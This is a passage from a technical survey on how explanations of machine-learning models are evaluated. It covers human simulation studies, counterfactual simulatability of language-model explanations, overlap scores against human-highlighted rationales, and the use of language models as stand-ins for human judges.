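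The study recruited 1,150 people and used the results of 723, about 30 for each condition in each of three tasks. One model told wolves from huskies by the background, such as snow or grass, and half of its answers in the test were wrong. Another told apart two families of leaves that most people don't know. The third, ResNet50, classified photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which it often confused, and half of its answers in the test were also wrong.

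| Heat map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map made without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved predictions for wolves and huskies, and vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did so for leaves. No method helped with foxes. The last row is a control that used maps of what tends to catch the eye in a picture, to test whether seeing any map at all makes people pay more attention. Colin and colleagues conclude from it that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the differences are small, and the one for leaves is in the opposite direction.

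Because the score is a ratio, a high baseline limits it. On average over the three sessions, Grad-CAM raised accuracy for wolves and huskies from 61.6% to 82.5%, a ratio of 1.34, and vanilla gradient raised it for leaves from 75.2% to 84.8%, a ratio of 1.13. Even perfect prediction for leaves would score only 1.33. The normalised gains, 0.54 and 0.39, are closer together.

Colin and colleagues think heat maps failed with the foxes because they show which parts of an image influenced the model, but not which features of those parts mattered. A map that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show whether the model relies on their shape, size or colour. In support, they found that the highlighted regions of the two kinds of fox looked very alike, more so than in the other tasks. They tested only three tasks, so this explanation is plausible but not established. It may also apply to visual question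 answering, where a 2018 study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, as summarised in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), found that heat maps didn't help people predict a system's answers.

An automated test of faithfulness also could not have predicted which maps would help. Deletion, which works much like Remove and Evaluate, had a weak and possibly negative relationship with usefulness. A map can be accurate and still too complicated for people to learn from. Colin and colleagues therefore object to simplifying explanations for a test. Kim and colleagues had done this with ProtoTree, whose tree has 511 decision points, by having judges make only the last two decisions.

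### Following an explanation to a new question

Colin and colleagues' judges formed an overall impression of a model from several explanations, but counterfactual simulation can test a single explanation. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied it to free-text explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (a different Chen led the work on *REV*). They asked GPT-4 whether it was hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. Anyone who reads this explanation will expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it gave the opposite answer.

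To turn such cases into a score, a language model writes new questions that the explanation might help with. Judges decide whether the explanation implies an answer to each one, and researchers discard the questions for which it doesn't. If $C^*$ is the set that remains, $h(x')$ the answer judges infer for question $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ the model's actual answer, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x') = o_{x'}\big]$$

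The term in the sum is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Suppose the explanation implies an answer to six of ten new questions, and the model gives the implied answer to five of those six. Precision is then 5/6, or 83%.

An explanation can be precise but apply to very little, so Chen and colleagues also measure how varied the remaining questions are:

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average similarity between two questions in } C^*$$

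Similarity between the questions was calculated from their shared words or their meaning. If all six questions ask about pork dishes in Morocco, generality is low. "Humans do not eat meat" is a more general explanation than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it would apply to more varied questions.

Judges often disagreed about what an explanation implies, so Chen and colleagues told them to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant and fill any gaps with common sense. Under this rule, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, because pigs are omnivores. If the model hasn't learned that pigs are omnivores, it may answer no without contradicting its explanation, but the test will still count this against it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* raises the same concern with an example in which a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea. If the new question is about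 a pea and a dollar bill, predicting the model's answer requires knowing what weight it would give a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include.

On StrategyQA, the yes-or-no questions that Jiang and colleagues also used, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4's. Precision did not clearly depend on whether the models wrote the explanation before or after the answer. To check the test itself, Chen and colleagues made the models justify the answer they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can detect explanations that are plainly wrong about the model.

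People then rated how plausible the explanations were, based on whether they were factually correct and logically coherent. Plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (0.012 by one measure, 0.021 by another). Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38, so noise in those ratings can't fully explain the result. Precision scores are also noisy, since each is based on about six questions, but only severe noise could hide a strong relationship this completely. Training models to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make the models' behaviour any easier to predict.

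Precision doesn't include a no-explanation baseline, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that the explanations added anything.

### When the answer is a whole text

Nobody can predict a news summary word for word. In Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, the judges therefore checked only whether the new text contained what the explanation had led them to expect. GPT-4 Turbo wrote summaries of news articles and explained what it had included, such as the key event or a quotation. The researchers split each explanation into such units and applied it to other articles that contained all of them. Precision is the share of the units that turn up in the new summary:

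$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{units of the explanation found in the new text}}{\text{all units of the explanation}}$$

If an explanation names the key event, a date and a quotation, and the new summary leaves out the date, precision is 2/3. GPT-4 Turbo also gave medical suggestions in reply to patients' questions. For this task, the researchers sorted the units into patient details, which the new question had to contain, and suggestions, which the new reply had to contain.

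| Task | Explanation written | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Before the answer | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | After the answer | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical suggestions | Before the answer | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical suggestions | After the answer | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that the method suits tasks that depend on skill better than tasks that depend on knowledge. A rule for summarising one article applies to the next, while a small change in symptoms can call for different medical advice. Precision rose to 1.00 when they gave GPT-4 Turbo its earlier explanation to follow. They take this as proof that the low medical scores come from the model's behaviour, not the method. But some of the shortfall may still come from the method, because GPT-4 Turbo also split the explanations, and it did so correctly for only 57% of the medical ones,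 compared with 96% for news.

The judges in this study checked finished texts and didn't predict anything. The study also had no baseline, which matters because most readers expect a news summary to mention the key event with or without an explanation from the model. A precision of 0.8 may therefore be due more to what news summaries usually contain than to the explanations.

### How the choice of questions affects the gain

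Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing baseline and examined how much depends on the new questions themselves. They changed questions from StrategyQA in seven ways. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 each wrote one set of new questions. Four further sets followed recipes inspired by the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation:

- A presupposition flip alters a condition that the question takes for granted. Instead of asking whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace bowling pins, the new question supposes that someone has altered them to the right size, shape and weight.
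- Lexical substitution replaces a key term with a related one, so that a cheetah has to outrun a sports car instead of a car.
- Scalar adjustment makes a quantity or degree stronger or weaker, as when "all birds" becomes "some birds".
- Contextualization adds a fact, for example that the animal someone wants as a pet is a large wild tiger.

The human study used 50 original questions, with GPT-4's answers and explanations, and seven new questions for each original, one of each kind. The 28 volunteers, all university students, saw an original question, GPT-4's answer to it and a new question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the new one. They chose yes or no, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and briefly explained their reasoning. They then repeated the task with GPT-4's explanation in view.

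| New questions | Without explanation (%) | With explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56 | 54 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46 | 47 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58 | 58 |
| Presupposition flip | 36 | 40 |
| Contextualization | 76 | 82 |
| Lexical substitution | 76 | 80 |
| Scalar adjustment | 82 | 84 |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700 (100 of each kind). Even if all the predictions were independent, this gain would not be statistically significant if more than about 58 of them switched between right and wrong, in either direction.

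Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38, though the volunteers' predictions were still wrong more than a third of the time. Hong and Roth count both changes as benefits of the explanations, but higher confidence is only a benefit if accuracy rises to match.

On presupposition flips, the volunteers did worse than chance, so they must have had a mistaken idea of how GPT-4 would treat the new condition. The explanations couldn't correct this idea because they were about the old condition. One volunteer noted that GPT-4 had said a purchase was possible "if all conditions align", but that the new question changed the conditions. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. They could also mislead, as when a volunteer reasoned that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers to people in more dangerous jobs, so it would call police work dangerous.

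Hong and Roth ran the same test with two language models as judges, using explanations by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. The weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gained 30 percentage points on average from explanations written before the answer and 32 from those written after it. The stronger one, GPT-4.1, gained 15 and 16 points. But unlike people, these judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong prediction.

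This difference accounts for much of the gap. For one set of questions about GPT-4, the weaker judge guessed on 57% of items without explanations and 91% with them, and its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%. When it did guess, it was right 84% of the time without explanations and 88% with them. If it had guessed at random between the two answers whenever it declined, its accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, a gain of about 16 points instead of 33. The language models' predictions agreed with the volunteers' on only about 60% of the shared items, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

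The best kind of question depended on the judge. Lexical substitution gave the weaker judge its largest gains in four of six settings. The stronger judge gained most consistently from scalar adjustment. It hardly gained from contextualization because it could already predict most of those answers. Researchers who tried several kinds of question and reported only one could make the same explanations look useful or useless. Choosing the questions in advance and publishing the results for each kind is safer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids invented questions by pairing real records, such as two patients who differ in at most two attributes.

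### Always seeing the explanation last

Hong and Roth's volunteers and Hase and Bansal's students all first made their predictions without explanations. The reverse order would be worse, because people can't forget an explanation once they have read it. But the usual order gives people a second try at every item, when they may correct a slip or notice something they had missed, and this adds to the gain attributed to the explanations. Boredom could reduce that gain.

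Colin and colleagues criticise Hase and Bansal for this. In Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, accuracy rose with all five kinds of explanation, by about 6 points on average. All five may have helped, but a second look alone could also have raised accuracy in every case. In the forward test, the average change was close to zero, so repetition can't have helped much there unless the explanations lowered accuracy. In Hong and Roth's study, the gain in accuracy is so small that a slight benefit from repetition could explain all of it, and repetition may also explain some of the added confidence.

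Colin and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each condition to different people. This requires more participants, because some groups will happen to be better at the task than others. A rotation like Shen and colleagues' needs fewer participants. Each judge gets explanations for half of the items, and another group gets them for the other half. Adding a group that makes its predictions twice without any explanation would measure the effect of repetition directly. Language models can start each prediction afresh, but Poché and colleagues warn that they can also predict the answer without using the explanation.

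### Enough for people but wrong about the model

Suppose a model calls an animal a wolf because there is snow in the picture, but the heat map highlights the animal's face. Most people can recognise a wolf from its face, so the map is convincing even though it doesn't show what the model used. Only some of the tests can expose this error.

| Test | Likely result for the false map |
|---|---|
| Comparison test | It beats an accurate map of the snow, because a face is better evidence for a wolf |
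| Uncovering test | It passes, because judges see the face and answer "wolf", as the model did |
| Forward simulation with a husky in snow | Judges predict "husky" with or without the map, so there is no gain |
| Counterfactual simulation with the same wolf on grass | Judges expect "wolf" again, and the model answers "husky" |

Scoring the uncovering test against the model's answer doesn't help here, because the face also leads judges to that answer. According to *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Treviso and Martins had people predict a model's output from explanations alone in 2020 and found some kinds of explanation useful, but their result has the same limitation.

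Forward simulation shows that the false map doesn't help people predict the model's answer, provided the test includes errors such as the husky in snow. But a faithful map that people can't interpret wouldn't help either. Counterfactual simulation distinguishes the two better, because the false map leads judges to make a definite prediction that turns out to be wrong. GPT-4's explanation about pork in Casablanca would probably pass an uncovering test, since a reader could easily infer from it that a BLT is hard to find there. The counterfactual question about pork belly showed that the explanation was misleading.

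The result also depends on how the input is changed. If the new picture shows a husky on grass, judges who trust the false map will predict "husky", and the model will give the same answer because the snow is gone. The false map passes the test because the animal and the background changed together. The change has to separate what the explanation names from what the model uses, but researchers usually don't know what the model uses. A wrong prediction doesn't prove that the explanation is false either, because the judge may have misread it or the model may have reacted to an incidental feature of the new input.

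One precaution is to make two edited versions of every explained input, one changing only the part the explanation highlights and the other changing only the rest. If the map highlighting the wolf's face is accurate, replacing the face should change the model's answer more often than replacing the snow.

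## Scoring explanations by overlap with human-written ones

An overlap score measures how closely a machine explanation matches a reference explanation made by a person. People make the reference for each item only once, and a computer can then score any machine explanation against it, whereas every test described so far needs fresh judgments for each new set of explanations. This practice is older than the uncovering test and still common. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) lists several overlap scores among the usual ways to check whether language models' explanations look reasonable to people.

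### How people make the references

For text, the simplest reference is a highlight. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven datasets in which people highlighted the words or sentences that support the correct answer. Rajani, a co-author, had objected to overlap scores in her thesis the year before. The datasets include the film reviews and MultiRC passages that Jain and colleagues later used in their uncovering test.

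Some of the original annotators stopped once they had marked enough evidence for the answer. A machine that finds the evidence they skipped would lose points, so DeYoung and colleagues had people mark all the evidence in at least part of the test data for several datasets, including the film reviews.

References can also be written reasons. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers two sentences and the correct label, such as "contradiction". Workers first highlighted the words they considered essential to the label, then wrote a reason using at least half of those words along with others they hadn't highlighted. In one pair, an adult "holds a stick" in the first sentence and walks away "empty-handed" in the second. The worker explained that holding a stick means using one's hands. About 11% of the reasons followed an empty formula, such as repeating both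 sentences with "implies" between them, and Camburu and colleagues had these rewritten. They then checked 1,000 reasons by hand and found an error rate of about 10%. Each test item has three reasons because a good reason can be worded in many ways.

For images, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (*Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, 2016) gave workers a blurred photograph, a question and the correct answer. Workers rubbed the picture with the mouse to sharpen as few regions as possible while still letting somebody else answer the question. A second group answered correctly from the partly sharpened pictures 78.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% for people who saw the original photographs. The sharpened regions used as references had therefore passed something close to an uncovering test, although the rest of the picture was still visible as a blur. When the first group wasn't given the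 answer, the second group's score fell to 75.2%, and workers counting the players in a picture, for example, sometimes stopped sharpening before they had found them all.

The references in all three collections support the correct answer. If the model's answer is wrong, an overlap score compares the model's explanation of that answer with a human explanation of the correct one. In Rajani's tennis photograph, a faithful map for the answer "baseball" would score badly, because a human reference would probably mark the racket.

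### Turning overlap into a number

Let $M$ be the set of words that the machine selects and $H$ the set that people highlighted. Precision is the share of the machine's words that people also highlighted, and recall is the share of people's words that the machine found. F1 combines the two:

$$P = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M|}, \qquad R = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,|M \cap H|}{|M|+|H|}$$

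Researchers call these token scores because they count single words or pieces of words. Intersection over union (IOU) divides the shared words by all the words that either side selected:

$$\mathrm{IOU} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M \cup H|}$$

DeYoung and colleagues count a machine's passage as a match if its IOU with any human passage is above 0.5, and they calculate F1 from the number of matches. This passage F1 ranked systems differently from token F1 when they tested two versions of the 2016 system by Tao Lei and colleagues on film reviews. The version trained on human highlights scored 0.285 on token F1 and 0.124 on passage F1. The version trained without them scored higher on token F1, at 0.322, but only 0.012 on passage F1, probably because it picked scattered words that rarely covered half of a human passage.

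Some explanations give every word a weight instead of selecting a few. For these, DeYoung and colleagues gradually lower the weight a word needs to count as selected, and plot precision against recall. The area under this precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is high if the words that people highlighted have the largest weights.

Heat maps and human attention maps can be compared by rank correlation. Das and colleagues shrank both maps to a grid of 14 by 14 cells and ranked the cells by importance. If $d_i$ is the difference between cell $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of cells, the correlation without ties is

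$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. With four cells, swapping the two most important gives 0.8, and so does swapping the two least important. The order of cells in an empty sky therefore affects the score as much as the order of cells on the object in question.

Agreement between human annotators sets a realistic upper limit for these scores. For the film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared each of two annotators with the majority and found a token F1 of 0.80, with precision of 0.69 and recall of 0.99. With two annotators, a word presumably has a majority only if both marked it, which makes near-perfect recall automatic. The precision is more informative because it means each annotator also marked about 69% of the words the other highlighted. If both marked similar amounts,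 the F1 of one against the other would also be about 0.69.

### A score of zero for good evidence

Take the nine-word review "The acting is superb and I loved every minute." Suppose an annotator highlights "acting is superb" and a machine selects "loved every minute". A reader could tell from either phrase that the review is positive, but the two have no words in common, so precision, recall and F1 are all zero. Other selections from the same sentence do better:

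| Machine's selection | Precision | Recall | F1 | Can a reader tell that the review is positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "loved every minute" | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| "acting is" | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | No |
| The whole sentence | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | Yes |

The only selection that is useless to a reader gets the highest score. Intersection over union (IOU) doesn't fix this, because "acting is" has an IOU of 0.67 with the reference and counts as a match.

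A second annotator might highlight "loved every minute", and the machine's score would then depend on how researchers combine the two references. A majority vote would leave no highlighted words. Merging the references would raise the machine's F1 from zero to 0.67, and scoring it against whichever reference it matches better would give 1. The last rule makes most sense when each reference is enough by itself, but it requires several references per item, which most datasets don't have.

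### What human highlights leave out

To serve as the standard, human highlights should at least contain the evidence a model needs. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested this in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* on six datasets, four of them from ERASER. They gave models only the highlighted words and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. They called a rationale sufficient if the probability hardly fell, and comprehensive if it fell a lot when they instead removed only the highlighted words.

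Human highlights often failed the test of sufficiency or the test of comprehensiveness. On five of the six datasets, they were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for a much simpler one. With RoBERTa, comprehensiveness was only about 0.3 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the words that people had not marked could often still support the model's answer.

One item from a dataset of abusive comments contains two personal attacks, but the annotators marked only one. Removing the marked attack changed the model's confidence by 0.001, because the other attack was enough. A machine rationale consisting of the unmarked attack would score zero on overlap, just like "loved every minute". In a fact-checking item, the highlight left out the title of the album the claim was about, and the model's confidence fell from almost 1 to almost 0.

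The problem was sometimes in the model. In one pair of sentences, a man "sits" on a couch in one and is "laying down" on it in the other. Most readers would see a contradiction in the highlighted words "sits" and "laying", but the model apparently had not learned it. RoBERTa had also trained on full texts, which look very different from a few isolated words. When Carton and colleagues retrained it on highlights alone, its accuracy on highlights rose for four of the six datasets. On three of those four, it was then more accurate than a model trained and tested on full texts.

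Carton and colleagues also deleted highlighted words at random and measured how quickly the scores fell. The results suggested that the highlights in film reviews contained a lot of redundant evidence, while those in MultiRC contained sentences that depended on one another. Overlap is probably a fairer measure for texts like those in MultiRC, because a machine that finds the right answer has less choice of evidence. In a long film review, two good rationales can easily fail to overlap.

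Some answers have no evidence to highlight. A comment counts as harmless if it contains no attack, so annotators highlight nothing in it, and any machine explanation that selects words gets an F1 of zero. Carton and colleagues conclude that researchers should not simply treat human rationales as a gold standard.

### High scores for the wrong reasons

Das and colleagues compared their human maps, which the *Grad-CAM* study also used, with the attention maps of two VQA systems of the time, HieCoAtt and the Stacked Attention Network (SAN). They also compared the human maps with a saliency map, which predicts where people look when they view a picture freely for three seconds. The saliency map doesn't depend on the question, so it can't explain an answer.

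| Compared with a human map | Rank correlation, all pairs | Rank correlation, centred human maps removed |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's map | 0.623 | – |
| Saliency map | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| HieCoAtt (question level) | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| SAN | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Random map | 0.000 | – |

The correlations between people and the two systems ranged from 0.246 to 0.264, counting HieCoAtt's separate maps for words and phrases. The saliency map did almost twice as well, mainly because photographers tend to put interesting things in the middle and people ask questions about them. A map that marked the centre of every picture had a correlation of 0.458 with the human maps. After Das and colleagues removed the human maps that resembled this one, the saliency map's advantage disappeared. These results show that an overlap score needs a baseline that ignores the question, as well as a random one. They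 are from 2016, so they don't show how closely current systems match people.

Overlap scores for text also need baselines. In CoS-E, the dataset of common-sense questions, random weights had an AUPRC of 0.594 because people had highlighted more than half of the words in these short questions. The best method DeYoung and colleagues tested reached only 0.606. On long medical articles, where the evidence is a tiny part of the text, random weights scored 0.014.

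Scores well above the baseline may still go to the less faithful explanation. DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of weighting words for the same network, so the answers were identical and only the explanations differed. These are the results for film reviews, where comprehensiveness is the average fall in the model's confidence when the top-ranked words are missing:

| Source of the weights | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness |
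|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 |

The first three methods rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Attention weights matched human highlights best, but removing the words that LIME ranked highest affected the model more. Attention had a higher AUPRC than LIME on five of the seven datasets, while LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness on all seven. LIME led on both measures for the other two datasets, so the two measures don't always conflict.

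Camburu and colleagues had a similar problem with written reasons. They used BLEU, a score from translation research that counts how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. For a human baseline, they scored the third human-written reason for each test item against the other two. They also graded reasons by hand.

| Who wrote the reasons | BLEU | Correct by hand (%) |
|---|---|---|
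| People | 22.51 | About 90 |
| Model that chose a label first | 22.40 | 35 |
| Model that explained first | 24.14 | 50 |
| The same with attention | 27.58 | 64 |

BLEU put the three models in the right order, but it scored the weakest model's explanations almost as high as human-written ones, and the other two models' explanations higher than human-written ones. The hand grades come from different samples, but the gap between 90% and 35% is far too large for that to explain. Camburu and colleagues decided that BLEU was unreliable for this task. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), later researchers have mostly agreed, and they compare 50 to 100 of a system's explanations with the human-written ones by hand.

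A newer example comes from medical coding, where a model reads a patient's record and assigns standard diagnosis codes. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) compared several kinds of rationale with evidence that people had marked. Rationales generated by general-purpose language models matched best, led by Gemini 2 Flash, and those taken from the coding models themselves matched very poorly. The coding models may rely on evidence that people wouldn't choose, or the extraction method may have failed to find what they rely on. The overlap score can't distinguish these possibilities, and replacing the rationales with Gemini's would raise the score without explaining the coding models any better.

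### Overlap compared with readers' results

Shen and colleagues report that LimitedInk's rationales for film reviews had a token F1 of only 0.34 against human highlights, with a precision of 0.26 and a recall of 0.50. These rationales covered half of each review, and in the uncovering test, readers who saw half the text judged about four in five reviews correctly.

The score of 0.34 may be no better than chance. A random half of a review would contain about half of the highlighted words, for a recall of 0.50. Its precision would equal the share of words that people highlighted, which was probably about 0.26, since random weights had an AUPRC of 0.259 on this dataset. Its F1 would then also be 0.34. This estimate is rough because LimitedInk is built on BERT, a network that can process only about 500 words at once. If LimitedInk chose from just the beginning of long reviews, a random choice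 would score nearer 0.3. But when the review was negative, readers clearly did better with LimitedInk's rationales than with random text, and the overlap score reflects little or none of that advantage.

The overlap score is an average over the whole test set, while the readers saw 100 reviews that LimitedInk had classified correctly. It would be fairer to calculate F1 for each of those 100 reviews and check whether readers did better on the ones with higher scores, which would require no new participants.

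In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) trained two similar networks to classify film reviews. One learned from the labels and from human highlights showing which sentences counted as evidence, while the other learned only from the labels. Judges saw two copies of the same review, each with one network's top three sentences highlighted, and chose the copy whose sentences better supported the label.

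The study covered the 166 test reviews that both networks had classified correctly. Judges preferred the network trained on human highlights for 43% of them and the other network for 20%, and called 36% equal. Excluding ties, a sign test gives a *p*-value of about 0.0003. The network trained on highlights picked opinions such as "the performances are absolutely breathtaking", while the other tended to pick sentences about the plot.

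Teaching a network to imitate human highlights probably made its explanations more convincing. But the study doesn't show that the preferred explanations had higher overlap scores, because nobody had highlighted the test reviews. Strout and colleagues argue that a machine's explanation can differ from a person's and still justify the decision well, and that people should judge it directly rather than score its overlap with human highlights.

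*Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) did measure both things on the same items. Five people answered each question, then read an explanation by GPT-3 or one of two T5 models and answered again. An explanation counted as useful if the majority went from a wrong answer to the correct one, not useful if they were wrong after reading it, and unsure if they were right both times.

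Joshi and colleagues compared each explanation with a human-written one using BERTScore, which can detect similar meanings in different words. Similarity was almost unrelated to usefulness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the correlation was 0.041 for StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions and 0.055 for OBQA's multiple-choice questions.

This is partly due to the categories. A good explanation counts as "unsure" if its readers already knew the answer, and comparing it with a reference can't predict what they knew. But if resembling a human explanation had helped readers much, the useful explanations should have been clearly more similar to the human ones than those that were not useful, and the correlation is too small for that.

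Usefulness in this sense also has a serious weakness, which is that a false explanation can count as useful. One explanation said that Al Capone was born in 1888 and that the Harlem Renaissance began in the late 1600s, rather than in the twentieth century. It counted as useful because readers correctly concluded that Capone could have read works from the movement. Someone comparing the explanation with an accurate reference might have noticed the wrong date.

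### When overlap is worth measuring

The strongest argument for scoring by overlap is its lower cost. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) estimates that having three people judge an explanation for a minute each costs $0.60, at $12 an hour. Judging 1,000 explanations from each of 20 versions of a system would then cost $12,000. If writing a reference took the same effort as judging an explanation, 1,000 references would cost $600 and could be reused for every version. Highlighting a long review takes more than a minute, but the saving would still be large.

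An explanation also gets the same score every time, while a new group of judges may disagree with the last one. A computer can compare a hundred versions of an explanation with the same reference without being influenced by the versions it has already scored.

Overlap is most informative when researchers know what the right evidence is. In CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of computer-generated scenes, the software that creates each question also records which objects it concerns, so the reference doesn't depend on human judgment. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) used this dataset in *VISFIS* to study when an explanation's resemblance to the reference indicates a correct answer. They sorted about four million of their models' answers by how faithful the explanation appeared in automated tests.

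Among the most faithful explanations, the model's answer was correct about 12.5% of the time when the explanation least resembled the reference, and about 90% of the time when it most resembled it. Among the least faithful, resemblance had essentially no relationship with correctness. A faithful explanation close to the right evidence is therefore a good sign that the model has answered correctly. Low overlap can also be useful when the explanation is faithful, because it may reveal that the model relies on the wrong object. But researchers have to establish faithfulness first, and they can't do that by measuring overlap.

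When the reference shows only what people would have used, a faithful explanation can score badly because it doesn't resemble a human one, as Rajani objected. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls this "the pitfall of plausibility". The problem is easy to overlook when a model relies on the same evidence as people, because a faithful explanation then scores well. If the model relies on something else, such as the snow behind a wolf, developers who choose between explanation methods by overlap would discard the method that revealed this.

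Some reference highlights come from language models, so scores against them partly measure resemblance to the model that made them. For *Learning to Explain* (2026), a language model highlighted several thousand sentences, using instructions tuned on small sets of human examples. Its highlights had a token F1 of 0.66 for sentiment and 0.88 for grammatical errors. In *LIME-LLM* (2026), two people checked some of the highlights that a language model had proposed. Approving a proposal is easier than choosing evidence independently, and someone who would have marked "loved every minute" might accept "acting is superb" when it is proposed.

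### What each test needs, rewards and misses

| Test | Needs | Rewards | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap score | A human-made reference for each item | Choosing the evidence that people chose | Other good evidence, and whether the model used any of it |
| Comparison test | Judges and two explanations of the same answer | Looking convincing | Whether either explanation is faithful or better than none |
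| Uncovering test | Judges who haven't seen the item, and a no-explanation baseline | Evidence that is enough for a reader | Evidence that people can't read, and whether the model used what they can |
| Forward simulation | Judges with and without explanations, and items that include the model's errors | Helping people predict the model | Faithful explanations that people can't apply |
| Counterfactual simulation | Edited inputs and the model's answers to them | Expectations that hold when the input changes | Anything the edits don't change |

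When researchers have both an overlap score and an uncovering test for the same items, they can look first at the cases where the two disagree. If overlap is low but readers answer correctly, this suggests that the reference left out good evidence, as with "loved every minute". High overlap when readers answer wrongly suggests that the machine's selection left out the one word that mattered, as with "acting is". Researchers can diagnose both cases without more participants by reading the two selections side by side.

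## Using language models in place of human readers

Testing explanations on people soon becomes unaffordable when a study compares many methods, datasets and models. Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people to test six kinds of heat map on three tasks. The *ConSim* study, which compares explanations of text classifiers, used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in place of people. It ran more than 23,000 prompts, each asking for 20 predictions, for about $7. Collecting the same number of answers from people would have cost over $55,000, even at the $0.12 that Wiegreffe and colleagues paid for one quick comparison.

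Language models also make a study easier to repeat. If the model is set to always output the most probable word, another laboratory can rerun the study and expect nearly the same predictions, as long as that version of the model is still available. But superficial details of presentation can affect language models' answers as well as people's. When Poché and colleagues reorganised ConSim's prompts and asked for one prediction at a time instead of 20, scores changed significantly for nine of the ten kinds of prompt, although the old and new scores were closely correlated (0.87).

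### Training a student model

One way to replace human readers is to train a second model, the student, to imitate the model being explained. If a student with explanations imitates it better than a student without them, the explanations must contain useful information.

Sun and two co-authors use this idea in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024), which Sun's thesis reprints. They compare extracted rationales made up of single words, links between words, or links between longer phrases. For each type, they train a separate student model to predict the original model's answers from the input with the top-ranked highlights added. The student also gets highlights when it is tested on new inputs.

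The choice of highlights can reveal the model's answer, although Sun and colleagues consider this setup safe from leakage because highlights add nothing that isn't already in the input. Suppose a method always highlights the first word of a review when the model's answer is "positive" and the last word when it is "negative". A student would learn this code from the training examples and predict almost perfectly, even though the highlights give no reason for any answer. People could learn such a simple code too, but a student that trains on thousands of examples may learn codes that no reader would notice. Sun and colleagues rely on earlier research, including 2022 work by Pruthi and colleagues, for the claim that a student's score approximates usefulness to people.

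### How ConSim works

The other way is to prompt an existing language model, called the LLM simulator, with the material a human judge would see. ConSim does this for concept explanations. These come from methods that split a classifier's internal numbers into patterns, called concepts, and describe each concept by the words that activate it most. If the classifier guesses people's occupations from short biographies, the words for a dentist concept might include "teeth" and "dentistry". Some concepts are less clear, such as one in the study's sample prompt whose words include "paris", "mit", "france" and "vincent".

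The test has three phases:

1. The simulator reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that count for or against each class.
2. It sees 20 texts with the classifier's answers. Some versions add the concepts that contributed to each answer.
3. It predicts the classifier's answers to 20 new texts, without explanations.

The classifier got half of the 40 texts wrong, so a simulator can't score well just by classifying them correctly. Some versions also replace class names like "Surgeon" with labels like "Class_0", so the simulator has to infer what each label means from the examples and concepts.

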